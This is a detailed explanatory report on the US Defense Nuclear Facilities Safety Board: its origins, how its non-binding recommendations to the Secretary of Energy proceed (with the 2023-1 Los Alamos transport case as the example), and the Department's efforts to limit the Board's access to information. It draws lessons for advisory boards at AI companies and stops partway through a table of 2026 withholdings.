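# The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board: what its non-binding recommendations changed, and what an advisory board at an AI company would need

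## The Board, the Department of Energy and the choice of advice over regulation

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (the Board) is a small, independent US government agency. It advises the Secretary of Energy on safety at the sites where the United States makes, maintains and dismantles nuclear weapons, and where it stores the waste from making them. The Secretary heads the Department of Energy (the Department), which is responsible for running the sites. Congress created the Board in 1988 with five seats, all for experts in nuclear safety. It has about 110 staff. The Secretary can decline to act on the Board's advice, even when the Board says that a plant is unsafe.

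In January 2024, the Board sent the Secretary of Energy a recommendation about Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The laboratory moves radioactive material around its site, and the Board found that its safety document did not analyse some possible accidents, such as a vehicle crashing off a steep cliff. The Board asked the Department to correct the document and strengthen its rules for such transport, but had no power to stop the shipments. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, describes the case. Before creating the Board, Congress had argued for most of two years over whether non-binding advice could be worth anything.

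### The facilities and what can go wrong in them

GAO counts about 100 defense nuclear facilities at 10 active sites. Hanford, in Washington state, produced plutonium for some 40 years and still holds much of the resulting waste. At Pantex, in Texas, workers assemble warheads. The law covers plants that produce or use nuclear material for national security purposes and the Department's own stores of nuclear waste, but not the navy's reactors. DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023) also excludes "functions relating to the safety of atomic weapons", so the Board's remit includes the buildings and the work inside them but not the design of the weapons.

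The most important accidents are unlikely but severe. The Board has often pointed out that the amount of nuclear material in a building is a poor guide to the danger, because some work puts high explosive next to plutonium, and an explosion could scatter the plutonium without a nuclear detonation. Waste is another hazard. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer, 2009), a history that the Library of Congress wrote at the Board's request, describes tanks of radioactive liquid at Hanford in which chemical reactions generate hydrogen. In 1957, a waste tank at Mayak, in the Soviet Union, exploded, contaminating several hundred square miles and forcing 11,000 people to evacuate.

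Most incidents are smaller. Plutonium workers handle the metal inside glove boxes, which are sealed cabinets with gloves built into the walls. Glove boxes sometimes catch fire, as one did at Los Alamos in June 2026. The Board counted it as the fourth preventable glove box fire since 2023, and federal officials said that most glove boxes in the building lacked the required automatic fire suppression, according to *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026).

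### One Secretary, two jobs

A company runs the reactor at a commercial power station, and a separate federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), licenses and inspects it. No such agency regulates nuclear safety at the Department's weapons sites. The Department writes the safety rules for its own plants and decides whether the plants comply.

Starting in 1942, the Army Corps of Engineers built the first weapons plants in secret, under the Manhattan Project, and judged for itself what was safe. It hired private companies to operate them, and contractors still do most of the hands-on work. In 1946 Congress transferred the plants to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, and told it both to make weapons and to set whatever safety standards it "may deem necessary or desirable". Congress broke up the commission in the 1970s, and the NRC took over regulation of civilian reactors.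 The weapons plants went to a short-lived successor agency and then, in 1977, to the new Department of Energy, which became responsible for both weapons production and its safety standards.

Under current law, the Board's mission is to inform the Secretary of Energy "in the role of the Secretary as operator and regulator", wording that Congress added in 2013. The same official is therefore responsible for how much plutonium work gets done and for whether it is safe enough to do. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons programme, is part of the Department and so is not an outside check either. The Department of Energy (2026) includes the NNSA in its annual report to Congress on its dealings with the Board.

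The courts limited the Department's self-regulation in one area. The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had discharged 2.4 million pounds of mercury, and in 1984 a federal judge ruled that the ordinary hazardous-waste law applied there, rejecting the Department's argument that the Atomic Energy Act exempted it. The ruling gave environmental regulators some authority, but the Department continued to regulate nuclear safety itself.

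### Why Congress wanted an outsider

The Department put production ahead of safety, most plainly at the Savannah River reactors in South Carolina. These reactors made tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the explosive yield of a warhead. Offenhauer reports that between 1979 and 1986 four of them ran at power levels substantially above what the emergency cooling system could have handled in an accident. The Department began to reduce their power only in late 1986, under pressure from the National Academy of Sciences and a Senate committee.

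In March 1979 about half the core of a commercial reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, melted. The NRC then put resident inspectors at every licensed site and demanded better training of operators, and the industry founded an institute to inspect its own plants. Very few of these changes reached the weapons complex. A panel that reported to the Secretary in 1981 found that the Department lagged behind the commercial industry in its requirements for selecting and training reactor staff, and had no department-wide programme for learning from the accident. Secrecy kept outsiders from pressing for changes, and the arms build-up of the early 1980s left the plants too busy to stop for maintenance.

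The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 was harder to dismiss, because one of the Department's own reactors, the N-reactor at Hanford, also had a core moderated by graphite, which can burn. The National Academy of Sciences then studied the production reactors at the Department's request. It concluded that they did not have Chernobyl's instability, but that the Department "relied almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety concerns". Meanwhile, Senator John Glenn of Ohio had been holding hearings on Fernald, a uranium plant in his state. The hearings established that more than 230 tons of radioactive material had leaked into the Great Miami River valley over three decades.

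The Department already had safety advice during these years, which complicated the case for setting up another committee. In the late 1950s an advisory committee on reactor safety called containment domes at the N-reactor "essential", but the Department's predecessor built the reactor without them. A 1966 report that urged major safety reforms stayed out of public view for 21 years.

Most of this evidence comes from people who wanted strong oversight, but their opponents had evidence too. The Senate Armed Services Committee, which had jurisdiction over the weapons complex, conceded the contamination but argued that the Department's safety record was a separate matter and much better. It could quote the same National Academy study, which credited the contractors with "excellent records of safe operation" and no major reactor accidents. A clean accident record is weak evidence of safety, though,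 when reactors have been running beyond the capacity of their emergency cooling. By May 1987 the Department itself had accepted that it needed some kind of independent oversight. The Board's own summary, *Our Mission and History*, says that Congress wanted to give the public "added assurance". Public trust was a large part of the motive, because the Department hoped to rebuild its plants and needed the public to accept this.

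### Adviser or regulator

Several bills were before Congress in 1987. One would have put the weapons complex under the NRC. Another, from Representative Norman Dicks of Washington, proposed a single administrator who could suspend operations at a plant and set limits on radioactive emissions. Glenn's bill proposed a weaker body, a board of experts whose recommendations the Secretary could reject, though rejecting some of them would require the President's agreement.

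Those who wanted the board to have real powers called self-regulation "the fox guarding the henhouse". They argued that a purely advisory body would be a "toothless tiger" that the Secretary could ignore without consequence, as earlier Secretaries and commissioners had. Environmental campaigners wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to take on the job, but the NRC objected that it was short of resources and had no experience of weapons work. It also preferred to keep civilian and military uses of nuclear energy separate.

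The case for an adviser rested mainly on national security. About half of the tritium in a warhead decays every 12 years, so warheads need fresh supplies, and in late 1987 Savannah River was the only source and was running below full power. Defence officials said that a regulator who closed it would be disarming the country unilaterally. They also worried about money, because the Secretary had ageing plants and a limited budget and had to choose between patching old buildings and replacing them. A regulator that insisted on every repair would make that choice for him. The Armed Services Committee feared that if the law gave a safety body a sweeping duty, groups hostile to the weapons programme could sue to make it use its full powers.

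Joseph Salgado, the Department's under secretary, rejected the criticism that an advisory board would be a toothless tiger. He argued that earlier committees had failed because the Department could ignore them in private. If the law made the new board's advice public and required the Secretary to reply, he said, public scrutiny would substitute for enforcement power. Glenn doubted this because much of what the Board and the Department would have to discuss was classified and the public would never see it, so he wanted the President as a backstop. Both sides were guessing, since nobody had tried the arrangement on these plants. After the Board's first year, GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1991) agreed with Salgado at least that openness was important, and judged public knowledge of the recommendations essential to confidence in the Board.

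The law that President Reagan signed in September 1988 was closer to the Armed Services Committee's version. It kept Glenn's independent experts, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms, but dropped his provision for general appeals to the President. Under the law, the President decides only when the Board finds an "imminent or severe threat" to public health and safety. The law also called for a report from the Board after five years on whether it needed stronger powers, a concession to those who thought the compromise too weak. Glenn called the law a scaled-down version of his proposal.

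The committee also settled how much safety the Board could ask for. The Board's recommendations must aim at "adequate protection" of public health and safety, a standard borrowed from the commercial nuclear industry, where it means reasonable assurance that running a plant will not endanger the public. The committee explicitly rejected a standard of zero risk. The Board must also consider whether its recommendations are technically and economically feasible, and since 2013 it has had to specifically assess the risk when there is enough data.

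The tritium argument for choosing an adviser over a regulator faded quickly after the Cold War, when the United States retired thousands of warheads and the Department could recover tritium from them. Yet when proposals for an outside regulator came back in the 1990s, the Board opposed them on much the same grounds. DNFSB's *Role of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (1998) warned that regulation causes delay, that delay in the weapons programme could damage national security, and that litigation might hold up even necessary safety upgrades. The Board had a stake, since one plan would have abolished it after ten years. But it had also told Congress in 1996 that it needed no more power, which is unusual for an agency. The pressure to produce has since returned. GAO notes that the Department is expanding its weapons work and speeding up operations.

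### What "non-binding" covers

The Board's recommendations are non-binding in content, so the Secretary of Energy may accept or reject them in whole or in part. The Board reviews the design of every new defense nuclear facility before construction starts, but nothing it does or fails to do "may delay or prevent" the Secretary from building. It evaluates the Department's safety standards but cannot write them, and it cannot impose fines.

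The DNFSB statute lets the Secretary of Energy reject a recommendation, but it requires him to answer each one in writing, by a deadline, and publish the answer. If he rejects one, the Board must either reaffirm or revise it, and he must then decide again and give his reasons to the public and to committees of Congress. If he accepts one, he must give the Board a plan for carrying it out. He must also give the Board access to facilities, staff and information. The Board can formally demand information by setting a reporting requirement, which the statute makes "binding upon the Secretary".

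At Savannah River, the Board could make the Department explain the design of a plutonium plant but could not make it change the design. The Department is building the plant, and the design assumed that workers would notice a spill or fire with their own senses and get out before they received any radiation. The Board pointed out that the Department's other plutonium plants do not rely on that assumption, and it required a written report and a briefing from the Department.

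People call both formal recommendations and letters of concern non-binding, but they are quite different, because a formal recommendation starts a sequence of reply, publication and second decision. In October 2025 The Spokesman-Review quoted a warning that after a year without a quorum, the three members it needs to act as a body, the Board could offer "only nonbinding advice". Its recommendations had never been binding, but it stood to lose the power to start that sequence.

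A court can enforce the Board's subpoenas, but the statute names no penalty for a Secretary who replies late or withholds a document. In the summer of 2026, the Board's chair told Congress that the Department had denied the Board unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous activities and operational databases, according to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026). The Board was poorly placed to insist because it had shrunk to a single member in October 2025, as Nuclear News reported in *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*.

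### Advisory boards at AI companies

A company advisory board is a group of people, usually outsiders, whom an AI company asks for advice on ethics or safety. It has no vote on what the company builds or releases, which the executives and the board of directors decide. An AI company resembles the Department fairly closely. It runs a hazardous technology, largely judges for itself whether that technology is safe enough, and has secrets to keep and strong reasons not to slow down. The Board is a useful test of advice because Congress gave it its own staff, a right to documents and a right to a public answer, which is nearly everything an adviser could ask for short of the power to give orders. If the Board's advice fails anyway, a company's advisers, who tend to have much less, are unlikely to do better. The main difference is that the Board's rights are in a statute and only Congress can take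 them away, whereas a company usually decides what rights its advisory board has and can withdraw them.

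## How a recommendation moves from draft to finished work

Section 2286d of title 42 of the U.S. Code, *Board recommendations*, governs the whole sequence. It gives the Board and the Secretary of Energy duties in turn, most with a deadline in days. The Board's Recommendation 2023-1, on moving radioactive material around Los Alamos, is a good test of how those deadlines work because the Secretary accepted all of it.

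The dispute began well before the formal sequence. A laboratory that moves plutonium along its own roads must either follow the ordinary federal transport rules or write a safety document that analyses what could go wrong. The Department publishes an approved method for writing these documents, called a "safe harbor", and a contractor who follows it is supposed to meet the Department's nuclear safety rule. DNFSB's *Recommendation 2023–01* (2024) traces the weaknesses at Los Alamos partly to that method, which relied on a 1997 guide that the Department had never updated. In 2007, federal reviewers noticed several of the same problems and made the contractor add a numerical analysis. The contractor removed that analysis when it rewrote the document in 2012, and the federal field office still approved it.

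The Board wrote to the Secretary about all this in January 2022. Eight months later, the Department agreed that there were problems to fix, and the laboratory introduced interim safety measures in March 2023. So an ordinary letter had led to a real change before the Board sent the Department a draft recommendation. The Los Alamos document and the 1997 guide still needed rewriting, and nobody had explained why federal reviewers kept missing the faults.

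### The draft stage

At least 30 days before it issues a recommendation, the Board must send the Secretary a draft with its findings, data and analysis. The Secretary may comment within 30 days, or longer if he asks and the Board agrees. The Department of Energy's *Desk Reference*, a guide for officials who deal with the Board, treats the comments as a chance to put the Department's views on record, and warns officials not to reveal yet whether the Department will accept the recommendation. The Board then votes to amend the draft, issue it unchanged or drop it.

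If the Secretary misses this deadline, the Board may proceed without waiting for comments. At every later step, delay hurts the Board more than it hurts the Secretary. In the Los Alamos case, the Board chose to wait. It sent the draft on 3 August 2023, and the 30 days ran out on 2 September. Jennifer Granholm, then Secretary, asked for more time on 15 September. The Board gave her until 2 November and asked the Department to request any future extension before the deadline.

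Congress added the draft stage in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2013. Before that, the Board sent the Secretary a finished recommendation and promptly published it. The stated purpose is to ensure that the Secretary is "adequately informed" and can contribute before the text is final. The change has some merit, because the Department knows its own plants and their costs, and the Board has to consider whether its advice is feasible. A factual error in a published recommendation would also give the Secretary an easy reason to reject it. At Los Alamos, federal officials approved a stronger version of the safety document a week after the draft went out, and the Board was able to take account of it in the final text.

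The objection to the draft stage is that it lets the Department pressure the Board in private. If the Board goes ahead, it must publish the Secretary's comments with the recommendation, but the law does not require it to publish the draft they refer to. If it drops the draft, it need not publish anything. Drafts that the Board dropped under pressure would therefore be the hardest to find. Congress may have had a similar worry, since it added a clause, which DNFSB reprints with its statute, saying that nobody should read the 2013 changes as causing "a reduction in nuclear safety standards".

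Granholm's comments on the Los Alamos draft are public, so readers can see what pressure the Board faced in that case. The draft called for a review of transport safety at all sites with defense nuclear facilities, and she asked the Board to limit it to the NNSA's sites because the Department's cleanup office had looked at some of its own in 2021. She also asked the Board to delete the part on federal oversight, or at least the half about corrective action. The Board kept the review of all sites and the oversight part, but it merged the two halves of the oversight part and gave the Department more freedom to choose corrective actions. These changes look like ordinary editing, but this recommendation was published, so the case is weak evidence about what happened to drafts that weren't.

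### Publication and the Secretary's answer

Once the Secretary has the final text, the Board must "promptly" publish it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices, and give the public 30 days to comment. It passes the comments on to the Secretary, who has 45 days from publication to answer. The Board can give him up to 45 more. He must accept or reject the recommendation and describe what he will do about it. He has to publish his answer when he sends it. The public then has another 30 days to comment, and the Board may hold hearings.

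The Board issued the Los Alamos recommendation on 26 January 2024 and published it on 8 February. Granholm asked for the extra 45 days on 21 March, three days before her deadline, according to the timeline in DNFSB's *Recommendation 2023-1, Onsite Transportation Safety* (2024). She accepted on 3 May. The law required her to publish her answer in the Federal Register at the same time, but it appeared three weeks later.

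The Department of Energy's *DOE Response to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Recommendation 2023-1* (2024) ends its reply to each of the six items with a formal statement of acceptance, but the Department's promises do not always match what the Board asked for. For example, the Board asked for an independent analysis of why federal oversight had failed. The Department accepted that item but promised only to "identify and implement applicable corrective actions", depending on what it found in its review of the sites. The law has no test for whether the response to an accepted item matches the Board's advice.

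A Secretary can also be open about the difference. The Department of Energy (2020) said it accepted only in part three of the items in an earlier Board recommendation on the Department's nuclear safety rules.

The law does not specify what happens if the Secretary never answers. The process that leads to him giving Congress his reasons begins only when he rejects something "in a response", and no rule treats silence as a rejection. On a literal reading, a Secretary who never answers therefore breaks the law but does not have to explain himself to Congress. Anyone copying this arrangement should fix that gap, for instance by counting a missed deadline as a rejection.

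### After a rejection

When the Secretary rejects any part of a recommendation, the Board has no deadline for reaffirming or revising it. Once the Board does either, the Secretary has 30 days to make a final decision and must report it, with reasons, to six committees of Congress: the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources. Until 2013 the report went only to two Senate committees and the Speaker of the House.

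The Secretary makes both the first and second decisions, so the Board gains no power from the second. But it can answer his reasons, or withdraw a demand that turns out to be impractical, before he commits himself in front of Congress. He can still refuse, as the Department did with Recommendation 2019-2, on the tritium plants at Savannah River.

### The plan and the work

Within 90 days of publishing his decision, the Secretary must send the Board an implementation plan for whatever he accepts. He can take another 45 days if he gives his reasons to the Board and the six committees. This extension does not need the Board's permission. Because the 90 days start at publication, a Secretary who publishes late also gains time for the plan. The Department of Energy (2024) wrote to the Board about its unfinished plan on 22 August, the ninetieth day. The extra 45 days ended on Sunday 6 October,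 and Granholm sent the plan the next day.

The law does not let the Board reject a plan, nor does it require the Secretary to publish one or invite comments on it. In December 2024 the Board's chair, Joyce Connery (2024), told Granholm that the plan broadly matched the Secretary's acceptance of the recommendation but fell short on oversight. The Department intended to correct only the safety problems its site review found. Connery warned that this would probably leave out the failures of federal oversight that the Board had described. The Department had asked the Board to remove the oversight item from the draft recommendation, but the Board kept it. The Department then publicly accepted the item but left most of it out of the plan.

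The Secretary must finish the work within a year of sending the plan. If it takes longer, he has to explain the delay to the committees and say when he expects to finish. The Department of Energy said in its May 2026 annual report to Congress that the work usually takes longer because of its scope and technical complexity. That explanation has some merit, since a new safety method for every weapons site has to pass through many offices.

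Still, from the start, the schedule in the Department of Energy's *Implementation Plan to Address Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Recommendation 2023-1* (2024) was far longer than a year. It allowed six months to review the sites, two more years to write a new method, and another two years for Los Alamos to rewrite its safety document. Los Alamos could have finished as late as April 2029 without missing a date in the plan, though the statutory year ended in October 2025.

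The Department was also late with the review, which was due on 7 April 2025 and reached the Board on 15 September, according to DNFSB's *Open Board Reporting Requirements and DOE Implementation Plan Deliverables*. The Department of Energy's *Extent of Condition Summary Report* (2025) confirmed the Board's main finding, that the Los Alamos document did not sufficiently identify hazards or evaluate accidents. It also reported that Hanford had made several shipments without a safety document that met the rule. The site had found this problem itself in 2020 and suspended such shipments. The reviewers concluded that "with a few exceptions" the sites were operating safely, but the covering letter to the Board repeated this conclusion without mentioning the exceptions.

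The Department told Congress in May 2026 that it had started on the new method but had paused all changes to its safety standards and directives because of executive orders. It gave no completion date, although the law requires one. The pause also delays Los Alamos, which cannot begin its rewrite until it has the new method. In July 2026 DNFSB (2026) told Congress that, across all open recommendations, the Department had met none of the implementation plan commitments that were due or overdue in the first half of the year.

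Los Alamos has interim measures, including traffic restrictions during some shipments, according to DNFSB's *Ensuring DOE can Safely Transport Nuclear Materials Within its Site Boundaries*. The laboratory adopted them before the formal sequence began. So far, the recommendation has added the review of the other sites and a federal promise to keep the interim measures in force until Los Alamos has a new safety document.

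### How long it takes

A recommendation takes 165 days to go from draft to plan if the Secretary accepts it, nobody asks for an extension, and the Board issues and publishes the final text as soon as the comment period ends. That is 30 days for comments on the draft, 45 for the Secretary's answer and 90 for the plan. The work can then take another year, for a total of 530 days.

The process takes longer if the Secretary rejects the recommendation, the Board reaffirms it, and he then accepts at least part of it. With the full extensions for his answer and his plan, the limits add up to 30 + 90 + 30 + 135 = 285 days, plus however long the Board takes to reaffirm. The year for the work brings the total to at least 650 days. Any extra time for commenting on the draft, which the law does not limit, would add to that. An AI company would need a much shorter timetable, since its products can change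 completely in that time.

The Los Alamos recommendation took 431 days from draft to plan, even though the Secretary accepted it.

| Stage | Limit without extensions | Limit with extensions | Recommendation 2023-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft to final recommendation | 30 days | None | 176 days |
| Final recommendation to publication | "Promptly" | None available | 13 days |
| Publication to the Secretary's answer | 45 days | 90 days | 85 days |
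| Answer to its publication | Same time | None available | 21 days |
| Published answer to plan | 90 days | 135 days | 136 days |
| Total | 165 days | No fixed total | 431 days |

The draft stage took the most time, and the Department was responsible for only about half of it. Granholm's comments arrived after 90 days, and the Board then spent 86 days finishing the text. The Board had already taken 19 months to get from its first letter to a draft. An adviser that wants quick answers has to work quickly itself, but the law puts almost no pressure on the Board to do so.

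### When the President comes in

In an emergency, meaning an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, the President decides on the recommendation instead of the Secretary of Energy. The Board skips the draft and sends its recommendation to both of them at the same time, with a copy to the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary of Energy then gives the President his view. The Board must promptly publish the recommendation once the President has it. The President must promptly tell the six committees what he decided and why.

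The emergency route is the closest thing the Board has to a right of appeal, because it moves the decision from the Secretary, who runs the plants, to the President. But the President chose the Secretary and is responsible for the same weapons programme, so he is hardly neutral. The route also sets no deadlines in days and does not require the Secretary to stop the dangerous work while the President decides.

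Only the Board can start either route, and it needs a quorum to do so. A temporary exception to the quorum rule still requires two members to agree, so once the Board was down to one member, it could not have sent even an emergency recommendation.

The Secretary also reports to the President and the six committees if he finds that the budget makes an accepted recommendation impracticable, or that carrying it out would affect his ability to meet the year's requirements for the weapons stockpile. The law does not require the President to approve this finding, and it gives the Board no formal reply. Almost every safety improvement costs money, so the exception could apply to many recommendations. To use it, though, the Secretary has to tell Congress in writing that money or weapons production is preventing a safety improvement, and Congress could give him the money.

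### Missed deadlines and the courts

Since lateness carries no penalty on either side, in practice the Board complains in letters and in its reports to Congress.

Section 2286f, the statute's provision on judicial review, applies chapter 7 of title 5 to "the activities of the Board". Chapter 7 is the part of federal administrative law that lets people ask a court to review what an agency has done or failed to do. Someone who thinks the Board broke its own rules, for example by issuing a recommendation without first sending a draft, therefore has an explicit starting point for a lawsuit.

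The sentence does not mention the Secretary, but a suit against him may still be possible, because chapter 7 covers federal agencies in general, including the Department. A person suing over a late answer would have to show that the delay had harmed them and that a court can enforce the deadline. Section 2286d does not help them show either. Congress wrote a stronger rule for the Board's subpoenas, but the statute has no equivalent for answers, plans or finished work.

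The Secretary's duties to answer the Board and to make a final decision after rejecting a recommendation would probably be easier to enforce than the duty to finish the work within a year. The first two are definite acts with fixed dates, whereas the law provides for a report when the work takes longer than a year. Even if a lawsuit succeeded, a court could order the Secretary to answer the Board but could not use this statute to make him agree.

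## The Board's right to information and the Department's attempts to limit it

The Board can advise only on problems it knows about, and the Department holds nearly all the evidence. The statute therefore protects the Board's access to information more strongly than its advice. The Secretary may reject a recommendation but has no general right to refuse a document. The Department has tried to narrow this access twice, in 2018 and in 2026. Congress overturned the 2018 restrictions within two years. By July 2026, the 2026 attempt had halted at least one safety review.

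### What the Board may ask for

The Board's main right to information is in section 2286c of the U.S. Code, *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy*. The Secretary must "fully cooperate" with the Board and give it "prompt and unfettered access" to such facilities, staff and information "as the Board considers necessary", which leaves the judgment to the Board. The Secretary may deny information only to a person who lacks the right security clearance or who "does not need such access in connection with the duties of such person". If the Secretary denies a written request on one of these grounds, he must tell the Board in writing. He and the Board must each report such denials to the defence committees of Congress every six months. The companies that run the plants must also give the Board access, but only to the extent that their contracts with the Department provide for it or they consent.

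Section 2286b of the U.S. Code lets the Board hold hearings and subpoena witnesses and documents on its own initiative. If someone refuses, the Board can ask a federal court for an order, and the court can punish disobedience as contempt. The Board can also, on its own initiative, impose reporting requirements that bind the Secretary and can cover classified information. In practice, it writes to him about a safety problem and sets a date for a report, a briefing or both. According to an October 2020 GAO report, the Board told Congress in 2003 that recommendations worked best on problems across much of the weapons complex, while reporting requirements got quicker answers on important safety issues.

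The Board can also station its own staff at the plants. In 2020 it had ten resident inspectors, at Hanford, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pantex and Savannah River. They watch nuclear work day to day and send the Board weekly reports, which it normally publishes. An inspector who attends the plant's meetings and reads its logs can find problems that the Board would not have known to ask about in a formal request.

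The Board can open a formal safety investigation into suspected failures. It opened one after workers at Pantex complained about quality control in making components that keep nuclear explosives safe during assembly and dismantling. In October 2025 the Board sent the Department 19 suggested improvements, according to a 29 April letter to the Secretary from Patricia Lee, who was by then the Board's only member (Lee, 2026).

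### How a review uses this access

Much of the Board's advice starts with a staff review of one plant or one safety system. DOE and DNFSB's *Supplementary Agreement for Memorandum of Understanding* (2022) describes the usual steps. The Board's staff send the Department an agenda, about four weeks ahead if the review is large, and ask for documents. The Department should normally supply these within 15 working days, or 20 if they are classified. The staff then visit the site, watch the work and question the people who do it. Before finishing the review, they share their preliminary findings with the Department so that it can correct factual errors.

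A review at Pantex in early 2026 required all of this. Workers there use electrical testers when they assemble, dismantle or refurbish nuclear explosives. Stray electricity from a tester could create a serious hazard inside the weapon. The testers also confirm that some of the weapon's safety components work, and Pantex relies on those components in its safety basis, the set of documents that shows how a plant can operate safely.

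The Board's staff asked for 33 documents: 4 from NNSA headquarters, 16 from Pantex and 13 from Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of US warheads. They held discussions at Pantex on 28 and 29 January and with Sandia on 10 February. Staff have to visit a site to see whether workers connect a tester the way the written procedure says, and they need documents to check what engineers tell them about what happens when a part fails.

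### Order 140.1

Until 2018 the Department's officials dealt with the Board under a manual. The Department and the Board had written the first version together in 1996. Some officials came to think that the manual conceded too much to the Board. For instance, it wrongly stated that the Board could reject implementation plans. In April 2017 the directors of the Department's national laboratories complained that the Department had let the Board become the de facto regulator of all the Department's operations, including some with no bearing on national security. The Department was also looking for rules to cut, under a presidential order on regulatory reform.

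In May 2018 the Department replaced the manual with Order 140.1, 18 days after showing the Board a draft. GAO found several conflicts between the order and the statute then in force. The order left out the words "as the Board considers necessary", which let the Department decide what the Board needed. It let officials withhold records covered by the Privacy Act and "predecisional" material, meaning drafts and internal discussions that precede a decision. It did not apply to facilities in the Department's lower hazard categories, where an accident would have serious effects only close by.

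The order also defined the public as people beyond the site boundary, so the Board would no longer have overseen the safety of the workers inside it. Yet since 1990 the Board had issued at least seven recommendations on worker safety, and the Department had accepted all seven without questioning the Board's authority. The Department told GAO that it had no basis for finding the order inconsistent with the statute. It produced a draft legal opinion on the meaning of "public" but no analysis of the other conflicts.

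For 25 years, the Board's staff had observed meetings at Pantex where experts debated whether work on nuclear explosives was safe. In 2018 NNSA barred them, saying the meetings were deliberative. It readmitted them in April 2020 on a trial basis and strictly as observers.

Responses to document requests also slowed, though unevenly. NNSA's office at Savannah River required five senior managers to review every document before it went to the Board's headquarters, and the office's median response time rose. The Department's cleanup office at the same site let contractors answer directly. It dealt with the vast majority of its requests, despite receiving about 3,700 between January 2017 and July 2020, compared with 550 for NNSA's office. Both offices were following the same order, so local managers probably caused much of the delay. The Department pointed out that it had supplied more than 4,000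 documents in about two years. When the Board took overdue requests to the Secretary in January and May 2020, his staff soon produced most of what the Board wanted.

Reduced contact also slowed the Department's work. The old manual had instructed officials to consult the Board's staff while writing an implementation plan, but the order did not. The Department wrote its plan for a 2019 recommendation on Pantex without that contact, and the Board found that the plan did not address the problem. After a public meeting, the Department agreed to write another. An NNSA official at the plant told GAO that involving the Board's staff earlier would have helped.

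Congress sided with the Board in December 2019. It replaced "ready access" in the statute with "prompt and unfettered access" and added the safety of employees and contractors to the Board's mission. It barred the Department from limiting access based on hazard category, allowed denials only under the clearance and need-to-know exceptions, and introduced the six-monthly reports. In June 2020 the Department issued a new order, 140.1A, which omitted the provisions that GAO had found to conflict with the statute.

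Congress was less direct about deliberative material. The amended statute forbids the Board to publish protected information that it receives, "including deliberative process information". The ban makes sense only if the Board is entitled to receive such material, and GAO read it as confirming that entitlement. But the statute only implies this right, and the Department disputed it again in 2026.

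### What the 2022 agreement left open

The amendment left unclear when a person does not "need" information. The Board read this as an ordinary need-to-know rule for individuals, which would let the Department refuse a particular employee but not the Board as a whole. Some lawyers at the Department and NNSA suggested to GAO that the Secretary could refuse more than that, but they did not say how much more. GAO recommended that the Board and the Department agree on a written interpretation.

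The Board and the Department set up a working group in October 2020. Leone (2020), in *After Turf Wars, DNFSB, DOE Working on Info-Sharing Accord*, reported that the group aimed to have an agreement ready by 26 February 2021. The agencies signed one a year after that date. ExchangeMonitor's *Deal makes clear DOE to fully cooperate with DNFSB fact finding* reported that the Department would restrict access "in only limited cases". But DOE and DNFSB's *Memorandum of Understanding* repeats the two exceptions from the statute, so the dispute over need remained. The memorandum also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, and either agency can end it with 90 days' notice.

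The practical arrangements in the two staffs' supplementary agreement were more useful. Resident inspectors, and the Board's engineers who cover sites without one, were to have much the same access as plant employees, including to databases, meetings and keys where appropriate. The Department promised to let the Board see and comment on draft safety directives, and to give it 90 days' warning of proposed regulations where practicable. The two staffs would try to settle disputes over access within 20 working days.

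Relations did improve. The Department denied no access requests in 2021 or the first half of 2022, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE green-lighted DNFSB access to nuclear sites in first half of 2022* (2022). The agreement can't fully explain this, because the Department had stopped refusing requests before it was signed. The change of administration in January 2021 may have mattered more.

### From delay to refusal

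The problems of 2025 began with unanswered requests. Lee (2026) told Congress in January that the Secretary had not formally denied any of the Board's requests in the previous six months, but that several were overdue. One concerned PULSE, an underground laboratory in Nevada for subcritical experiments, which test nuclear material without setting off a self-sustaining chain reaction. NNSA's leaders were considering exempting it from requirements on automatic fire suppression, the safety of people inside and underground facilities. An expert analysis within NNSA had found the exemption technically unjustifiable. The Board's staff spent five months trying to discuss the fire strategy with NNSA. While they waited, NNSA conditionally approved the exemption, so the Board lost its chance to advise before the decision.

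Open refusals began later that month. NNSA had removed the Board's staff from a regular call about safety at its sites, and on 28 January it declined to let them back. The next day, without telling them, it stopped sending them reports from its Nevada office. In February it cut off their access to the office's databases. The Board had no resident inspectors in Nevada in 2020, and its staff used these reports and databases to follow what was happening there.

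On 10 March James McConnell of NNSA and Greg Sosson of the Department's cleanup office sent field office managers a memorandum on dealing with the Board. Lee attached the full text to the April letter. McConnell and Sosson told managers to cooperate with requests that fell within the Board's authority, and correctly reminded them that the Board's staff cannot direct operations. If managers thought a request might fall outside that authority, or were unsure, they were to provide nothing for the time being and refer the request to headquarters and the lawyers. This made doubt a reason to withhold information, and the memorandum set no deadline for resolving it. The memorandum was also to take precedence over existing orders, including 140.1A, until the Department rewrote them.

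The Board's acting general counsel raised objections with the Department's lawyers on 18 March and asked for a meeting. By 29 April they had not replied, and Lee wrote to the Secretary, Chris Wright. The letter set a 30-day reporting requirement for Wright to explain how he would meet the overdue requests or formally deny them under the statute. A formal denial would at least have made him responsible for the refusal and required him to give Congress his reasons.

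Wright had not replied by 10 July, when Lee (2026) sent Congress the Board's next report. Lee called the access problems the most significant in the Board's history and listed eight explicit denials since January.

| What NNSA withheld | Latest refusal or restriction | Reason NNSA gave |
|---|---|---|
| Regular safety and operations call with its sites | 28 January | Only for NNSA staff and contractors |
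| Nevada office reports and startup notices | Redacted copies after a renewed request on 19 March | Some content concerned other facilities |
| Nevada schedule for safety documents | Redacted copy after a renewed request on 19 March | Some content concerned other facilities |
| Weekly highlights from the Y-12 plant | 13 April | Deliberative or pre-decisional |
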